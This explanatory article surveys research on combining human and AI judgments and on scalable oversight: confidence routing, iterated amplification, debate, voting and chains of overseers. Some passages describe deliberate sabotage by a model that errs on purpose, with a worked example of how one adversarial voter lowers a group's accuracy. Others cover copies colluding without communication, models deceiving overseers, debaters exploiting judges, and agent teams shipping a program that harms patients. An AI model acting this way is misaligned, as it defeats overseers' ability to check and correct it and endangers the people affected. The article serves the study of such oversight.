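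When people were better than the AI alone, combining the two beat the people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When the same design was used for detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

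Newer AI has not changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across studies and not a tested cause.

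### Sending uncertain fact-checks to people

A developer can collect human and AI verdicts separately and use a rule to choose between them, which avoids relying on people to judge the AI's advice. In *confidence-based routing*, the developer keeps the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and uses the human verdict otherwise. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as correct.

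The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The majority verdict was its answer, and the share of runs that agreed was its confidence, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. 475 online workers also rated the sentences without help, about five to a sentence. The routing rule used the workers' majority verdict whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

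| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with low AI confidence | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| Routing by confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the human majority on all sentences. Using that figure would raise the 82% to 87%, which is still below the AI's result.

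The AI's confidence works as a selector because the AI's accuracy is 32 points lower in the uncertain group than in the confident group, while people's is only 11 points lower, so people are more accurate than the AI in the uncertain group. Confidence doesn't show who is right about any particular sentence, so switching all 280 sentences to the human verdict replaced some right answers with wrong ones, but it produced about 30 more correct answers overall.

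Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so routing would probably gain slightly less on new ones. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so routing can help without that exact threshold.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than the people were. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output and a tenth saw none. Without help, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time. Showing raters the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, without its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help raised accuracy significantly.

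This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy was 86% where the AI was right but only 69.8% overall, which implies that it fell to about 45% where the AI was wrong. Offering a separate set of raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance on the AI.

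In a larger round, the majority verdict of people who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing to them raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the two-point difference from the first round's 89.3%, because the larger round was open to people who had taken part before.

A third round, with more practiced raters, supports that suspicion. The average unassisted rater scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing to unassisted people scored 90.3%, and routing to people who saw the evidence scored 90.5%. Routing still helped, but showing people the evidence now added only 0.2 points. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered the score to 88.9%.

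### Harder and more varied tasks

A later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested routing on a wider range of tasks, with questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, the majority vote of non-expert raters scored 49.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain over the AI of about four questions out of 952. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so the AI was right and the majority wrong on about 28%. By the two-member condition, a selector could beat the AI only by choosing correctly on more than about 76% of the questions where only one of them was right. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

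In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where people had more to contribute. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message is deceptive, and which of two replies a user preferred. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. In all, 416 online raters gave 35,613 judgments, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

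People scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. People alone were right on 12.7% of questions and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so a selector that always chose the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%. Errors by people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. On the questions set aside for testing, coverage was 79.1% for Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini.

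By the two-member condition, a selector beats Sonnet if it is right on more than 15.5 ÷ (12.7 + 15.5) = 55% of the one-sided disagreements, which is a low threshold.

Shi and colleagues tried several measures of the model's confidence, such as its own estimate and the agreement among five of its answers. One rule for combining the judges used the more confident judge's answer. Another sent a question to people when the model's confidence fell below a fitted threshold. A third used both judges' confidence to predict each one's chance of being right. They tested the rules on all 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and pair of judges. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone.

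Comparing the rules with the better source on each dataset is a strict test, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand which source that was. Across all 3,163 test questions, the best rules for combining Sonnet's and unassisted people's judgments scored 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone, a statistically significant gain. This was less than a tenth of the oracle's gain of about 12 points.

### Why a low threshold was hard to beat

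Always following Sonnet gives the right answer on exactly 55% of the one-sided disagreements, so a selector can reach the threshold without any information about individual questions. To exceed it, the selector needs some information about which judge is right. A selector that was right on 65% of these disagreements would gain 2.8 points, and one right on 75% would gain 5.7.

The confidence measures supplied little of this information. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher on a random right answer than on a random wrong one 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters was higher 64% of the time. These figures overstate how useful confidence is for choosing between Sonnet and the raters, because a question that Sonnet gets wrong may also be hard for people. When Sonnet's five answers were split, people were right in 33 of the disagreements about cultural knowledge and Sonnet in 17,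 but on reasoning problems Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11. A single rule for both kinds of question can't fully exploit either pattern.

Confidence is also no help in catching errors that a model makes every time. On unsafe tasks for a household robot, people could have corrected Sonnet in 39 cases where all five of its answers gave the same wrong verdict. Under the rule of using the more confident judge's verdict, Sonnet's answer was kept in all 39.

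Using human answers on more questions corrected more errors but also introduced new ones. Human answers could have corrected 418 of Gemini's errors. The rule that follows the more confident judge corrected 86 of these, but its net gain of 0.9 points implies that it also replaced nearly 60 right answers with wrong ones. The threshold rule sent only 54 questions to people and corrected 15 errors. The third rule always chose Gemini's answer. With Sonnet, the third rule used the human answer on 83 more questions than the first rule did, which corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

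### How assistance spreads the model's errors

In the same study, some raters got help from a model. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument, but wasn't shown Sonnet's confidence. Another group worked through subtasks set by Gemini, many of them already filled in. Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks.

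The questions people got right changed a lot, which these averages don't show. The next table shows the change for Sonnet's candidates. The correlations and the last three figures for assisted people are calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report.

| | Unassisted people | People shown Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where Sonnet is right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
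| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Oracle selector | 78.0% | 72.4% |
| Error correlation with Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.62 |

With Sonnet's help, people's errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's errors did. The best score any selector could reach fell by more than five points, although people's own accuracy fell by less than one point. Gemini's subtasks had a similar effect, lowering people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions Gemini got wrong.

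Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On deception questions where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these questions, a trading agent had acted on insider tips and disclosed them in a message to its manager. All three unassisted raters correctly judged the message not deceptive, while the three who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, though with less confidence on average.

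Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign raters to conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The assisting models also couldn't search the web, while the models they were compared with could on two of the datasets. But the two earlier studies found effects in the same direction. In the fact-checking study, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts lowered their accuracy where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, which raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

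### Why one study gained more

| | Jain and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fact-checking | Eight datasets in six domains |
| AI and human accuracy | 87.7% and 80.6% | 65.3% and 62.5% |
| Source of AI confidence | Agreement among about 33 runs | Several measures, including agreement among five answers |
| Threshold | Chosen on the scored questions | Fitted on separate questions from several datasets |
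| Gain from routing to unassisted people | 1.6 points | 0.9 points with Sonnet, all test questions together |
| Help shown to raters | Most useful form: evidence without a verdict | Candidate answers or subtasks |

The gap between the studies is smaller than their headline results suggest. Both gains in the table are relative to the AI alone on all questions, while the average loss of 0.3 points comes from the stricter comparison within each dataset.

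AI confidence is also easier to use when all the questions come from a single task. In fact-checking, a given level of confidence corresponded to roughly the same accuracy from one sentence to the next, but this did not hold across eight datasets. After rescaling, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points on average when all the questions were pooled, but by 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. A confidence threshold fitted to the pooled questions can therefore be wrong for every individual task.

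The part of the newer study most like the older one supports this explanation. On 240 factual questions that require web searches, Sonnet scored 81.2%, unassisted people scored 80.4%, and the best rule for routing questions between them scored 86.2%. Combining people and AI therefore helped on similar tasks in both studies, even with a threshold fitted on other questions. But Gemini alone scored 89.2%, so a developer with access to both models would have done better with Gemini than with Sonnet and people combined. Adding people to Gemini gained at most 0.4 points, or one question.

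## Iterated amplification: the argument and its conditions

Iterated amplification gives the person and the model different jobs, whereas in most human-AI experiments both judge the same question. The person divides a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. If the person and the copies together do better than the model alone, their answers can be used to train a better model, which then helps the person with harder questions.

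### How the scheme works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that no person can do or judge unaided, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. In the paper's notation, $H$ is the human expert, $X$ is the model and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is $H$ working with several copies of $X$. $H$ might ask one copy to compare costs and another to look for groups of passengers that each design would serve badly, then weigh the answers. Developers train $X$ to predict the answers $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ gives, then repeat the process with the improved $X$.

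At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only easy questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then split slightly harder questions into parts that $X$ can handle. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. Because the process uses no outside measure of success, its goal is implicit in how $H$ divides questions and weighs the answers, and $X$ has to learn $H$'s values along with the skill.

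The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, $X$ received a permutation $\sigma$, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another, and had to say where an item would end up after $\sigma$ was applied many times. The program split these questions using

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

To find where 32 applications lead, it asked $X$ where 16 lead, then asked the same question again starting from the result.

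$X$ learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments showed that the loop can be stable, but not that people can split real questions, because a program did the splitting. The program always split questions validly and received correct answers to the most basic ones, such as where a single application leads.

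### Splitting and selecting

If a model can handle 16 applications of the permutation but not 32, two calls in sequence, each applying it 16 times, will produce the answer for 32. A vote among a thousand copies attempting all 32 at once would produce it only by luck. Splitting a task can therefore succeed even when coverage is zero and selecting among answers can't.

However, splitting a task makes errors more damaging. If each of ten parts is independently right 99% of the time, all ten are right only 90.4% of the time. If the ten outputs were instead rival answers to one question, a perfect selector would need only one of them to be right. Splitting therefore adds capability but reduces reliability, and selecting can restore some of what is lost.

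### The argument as four premises

The case for iterated amplification as a way to supervise stronger models rests on four premises:

1. A group of current models, coordinated by a person, judges better than one of those models alone.
2. The group's judgment is good enough to train a stronger model.
3. Training passes the group's gain on to the new model.
4. Errors don't build up as the process repeats.

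### Does the group judge better?

Christiano and colleagues call it their key assumption that a group of copies working together outperforms a single copy. They argue that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because ten copies that do 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. Copies can also work one after another. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite their members' conflicting interests, and the copies have no such conflicts.

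When the models are copies of one model, their combined answer only has to be better than a single copy's, which is a fairly low standard because no copy is better than the others. But asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little, because it tends to repeat its errors. Most of the gain has to come from splitting the question into parts and from the person who combines the answers.

A badly organized team of model copies can do worse than a single copy. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both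 goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs sacrificed more patients to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore didn't predict how a team of its copies would do on the other.

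Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and this lead shrank to 4 points once a regression accounted for those three behaviors. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well.

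Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and having the manager write down the safety requirements raised the teams' sepsis score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agents' level.

This partly supports the defenders of amplification, since reorganizing the team was enough to close the gap. In their scheme, $H$ reads every answer and decides how to combine them, whereas the manager in the basic team only divided and assigned the work. But $H$ may still miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together, so someone has to test the combined result.

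### Is its judgment good enough to train a stronger model?

How good the group must be depends on how the new model learns from it. If the new model imitates the group's answers, the group only has to be better than the current model. The new model will usually fall slightly short of the group, as $X$ always did in the 2018 experiments. If the new model is trained to earn high scores from the group, the group must also recognize faults in answers that it couldn't have written itself. A low false acceptance rate then matters most, because training pushes the new model toward whatever the group wrongly accepts.

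The group doesn't have to close the whole gap if the student can become more accurate than its labels. Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggests having a person and several copies of a weaker model label the data, then training a stronger model with methods that help it learn correctly despite errors in the labels. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists several such combinations but warns that generalizing to tasks nobody can check takes a "leap of faith". A very capable model might recognize those tasks and deceive its overseers on them.

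### Debate as a way to improve the selector

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Debate is meant to make the selector more accurate without changing the candidate answers.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate on all nine tasks. Debate also beat a judge working alone when only the debaters could read a source text, but otherwise its advantage over a lone judge was small or absent.

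They also let the model choose which answer to defend. A consultant with no opponent then convinced the judge equally often whether the consultant's answer was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, the judge rejected its wrong answers much more often and accepted its right answers slightly less often. Debate is therefore less likely than consultancy to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

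Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge then gave a verdict. In three of five model pairings, the critic reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy.

In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so longer debates may not be worthwhile.

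For the test suite in the earlier examples, a reduction of this size, from a 20% false acceptance rate to 12%, would raise the limit on accuracy from 82.6% to 88.8% when half the candidates are correct.

People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. The study was designed so that about half the judges held a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%, less than eight points above it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

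Panels showed the same contrast. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but larger panels of AI judges brought no significant gain. When AI judges discussed a case in panels without diversity, correct minorities abandoned the right answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted it. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

These tests used debate only to reach verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained the debaters on a weaker judge's verdicts. The judge's performance remained stable, but accuracy levelled off lower than it did with training on verified answers. The researchers still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them further.

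### Does training keep the gain?

Training a model on its own majority answers, as described earlier, is a simple version of the loop without the person or the splitting of tasks. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on two sets of mathematics problems, its best accuracy on new problems matched the best it reached when trained on correct answers. On a third set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps at about three quarters of the final level reached with correct answers, then declined.

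The model's reward rose sharply just as its accuracy collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model trained this way. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, this model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for other questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

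Iterated amplification has two safeguards that this loop lacks. A person guides each round, and splitting the task adds answers that no copy could give alone. Shafayat and colleagues also found that a developer can use a small set of correct answers to tell when to stop the loop. For tasks that nobody can judge, the developer would have to use easier questions instead and assume that the harder ones follow the same pattern.

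### How errors build up over rounds

Suppose each copy gives a bad answer 1% of the time, independently, and $H$ splits every hard question into ten parts. If one bad answer makes the final answer bad, the group fails on $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$ of hard questions. A new model that imitates the group has the same failure rate. After another round of splitting questions into ten parts, the group fails on 63% of them.

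Christiano described this problem in 2016 and called the task of reversing it *reliability amplification*. The proposed solution replaces each call with three copies that discuss the question, each propose an answer and vote on the proposals. Let $\varepsilon$ be a copy's failure rate and $q$ the chance that a bad proposal wins when only one of the three is bad. For small $\varepsilon$, if the vote fails whenever two or more proposals are bad, its failure rate is about

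$$3q\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

If sound copies always recognize each other's good answers, $q$ is zero and the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%. If the bad proposal wins one time in ten, the rate falls only to about 0.3%. If sound copies can't recognize good answers at all, the bad proposal wins a third of the time and voting doesn't lower the failure rate.

The $\varepsilon^2$ term also depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose all copies fail together on 0.3% of inputs and independently on another 0.7%. A vote of three then lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.31%, and adding more copies cannot lower it below 0.3%. The table shows these rates over three rounds, assuming that $H$ always splits a question into ten and that the new model copies the group's failures exactly. The last column includes only the failures that all copies share.

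| | Single calls | Votes of three, independent failures | Shared failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call at the start | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| After one round | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| After two rounds | 63% | 0.03% | 26% |
| After three rounds | over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 95% |

If failures are independent and recognition is perfect, voting removes more failures than splitting adds, as long as each copy fails less than about 3.5% of the time. Shared failures grow almost tenfold in each of the first two rounds, because a new model that learns them from the group passes them on to all its own copies. The 0.3% floor therefore holds for only one call.

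The table rests on the pessimistic assumption that every bad part spoils the answer. In the 2018 experiments, the splitting program could return a question mark when the parts contradicted each other. The group's accuracy on questions one level deeper was only slightly below the model's accuracy on the current level.

Voting can also protect a very long chain of steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At each move the system sampled answers until one led every other by $k$ votes. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

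$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of 1% per answer, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99%. The actual error rate was lower, and the system made no mistakes with a lead of three.

The conditions were favorable, since each move had one right answer and the prompt supplied the strategy. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, some moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced these repeated errors. If the model's most likely answer had been wrong on even one move, more votes would have made failure more likely.

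### When voting on answers is harder

Ordinary computers also guard against errors by repeating a calculation and taking the majority answer. Christiano gives three reasons why this is harder with open-ended judgments.

Many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. Copies that chose different good answers may have no way to agree, and then the failure rate stays at 1%. Long tasks make this worse, because choosing one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. To avoid this, the copies would first have to agree on a shared plan.

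The method also needs members of roughly equal ability. A much more capable member trying to make the group fail could persuade the others, or tip the vote toward whichever of the others' proposals has a flaw they can't detect. Finally, copies that criticize each other's proposals have less time to think about the question, so voting may lower the quality of the group's answers.

The whole process works only if capability and reliability can rise together. Suppose a round of splitting adds $\Delta'$ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while a round of voting costs $\Delta$ in capability and divides the failure rate by $R$. After $m$ rounds of splitting and $n$ of voting, capability has risen if $m\Delta' > n\Delta$, and reliability has risen if $n\log R > m\log R'$. Some mix of rounds achieves both exactly when

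$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

If splitting multiplies failures by 10 and voting divides them by 33, the condition holds even when a round of voting removes half the capability that a round of splitting adds. Once only shared failures remain, voting no longer reduces failures ($R = 1$, so $\log R = 0$), and no amount of it can offset the failures that further splitting adds.

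*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, raises the broader objection that Christiano's replies can settle one difficulty while making others worse. Its author sees no concrete arrangement in which the whole scheme works. The conditions above do conflict. Smaller parts are easier to answer but give the group more chances to fail, and mixing different models makes their errors less similar but their abilities less equal.

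### Inputs on which every copy fails

A vote can't correct a failure that all the copies share, such as when a certain phrase makes every copy fail or an argument persuades every copy although it shouldn't. These failures need a different remedy, which Christiano called *security amplification*. It aims to make inputs that cause failure harder to find.

Christiano proposed that no copy see the whole input. One copy might read a single word, another might receive a description of how two words relate, and others would work only with such descriptions. An attacker could then no longer write the dangerous phrase directly, and would have to get the copies to produce it while they varied their wording at random.

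This protects against a bad argument only if the copies can judge an argument without reading all of it. Christiano later concluded that the method couldn't work on its own. The whole system may also remain vulnerable even if each copy is protected, because many small, harmless steps can add up to a harmful result.

### What different models add

Using different models is a more direct way to reduce shared failures. If two members each fail at rate $\varepsilon$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they fail together at rate $\varepsilon^2 + \rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. A vote of three fails at least as often as an average pair of its members fails together. The next table shows this minimum failure rate for members that each fail 1% of the time, using error correlations from the studies of model judges.

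| Three votes from | Error correlation | Failure rate of the vote, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One small Qwen3 judge, asked repeatedly | 0.95 | 0.95% |
| Different models from one family | 0.44 | 0.45% |
| Models from different families | 0.39 | 0.40% |

Using different models instead of calling one model repeatedly could cut the minimum by more than half, and choosing those models from different families would lower it only slightly further. The correlations come from tests on which the judges erred far more than 1% of the time, so rare failures may overlap more or less than the errors in these tests did. Adding a human judge could reduce the overlap further, but only if that person judges before seeing the models' answers, because people shown a model's answers tend to adopt its errors.

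### If a member errs on purpose

A model that errs on purpose can choose which questions to get wrong. Its copies could also fail together without communicating, because all of them would recognize the same opportunity. Their failures would then coincide when it mattered, even if they looked independent in ordinary tests.

Even one such member in a mixed group can do more harm than its test score suggests. If three independent members each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Now suppose one of them is adversarial and can detect when the other two disagree. If it answers incorrectly on those questions, which make up 18% of the total, and correctly on the rest, the vote's accuracy falls to 81%. Its own accuracy would be 82%, so it would look only slightly weak, but the vote would be less accurate than either honest member alone.

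Ansh therefore recommends two kinds of evaluation. If no model errs on purpose, researchers can test a supervision method on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the method. If a model might err on purpose, one team should modify copies of it to undermine the method, and another should show that the method still works. This second test may be too strict for methods that examine a model's internal workings, because the first team could also change those workings in ways a real model couldn't.

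Splitting a task among copies of a model may make deliberate errors harder. A copy that sees only one small step has less information about when sabotage would succeed, and Meyerson and colleagues expect narrow roles to limit collusion. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests adding many consistency checks, such as comparing a model's answer to a whole question with the answer assembled from its parts. Each check makes lying harder, but a model that is capable enough and lies consistently could still pass them all.

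### Chains of overseers

Repeated oversight can also fail if a single step fails. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper rates models with Elo scores, which come from chess and predict one player's chance of beating another. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step.

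In the simplest case, skill at the oversight task rises by one Elo point for every point of general ability, for both sides. Let $g$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of steps and $a$ the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$\left(1+10^{(g/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

More steps make each opponent easier to oversee but add opportunities to fail. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

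| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Adding steps to a chain of oversight helps only when the task favors the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the chance of success. When the task doesn't favor the overseer, a chain is worse than overseeing the strongest model directly.

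Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games between language models. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, they predict success rates of 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random.

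These predictions extrapolate from single-step games to chains that nobody has run, and they assume that the steps are independent. A model that learned a fault from its overseer might overlook the same fault in the next model, so failures at different steps would depend on one another. The attackers were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and models trained to deceive might be harder to oversee.
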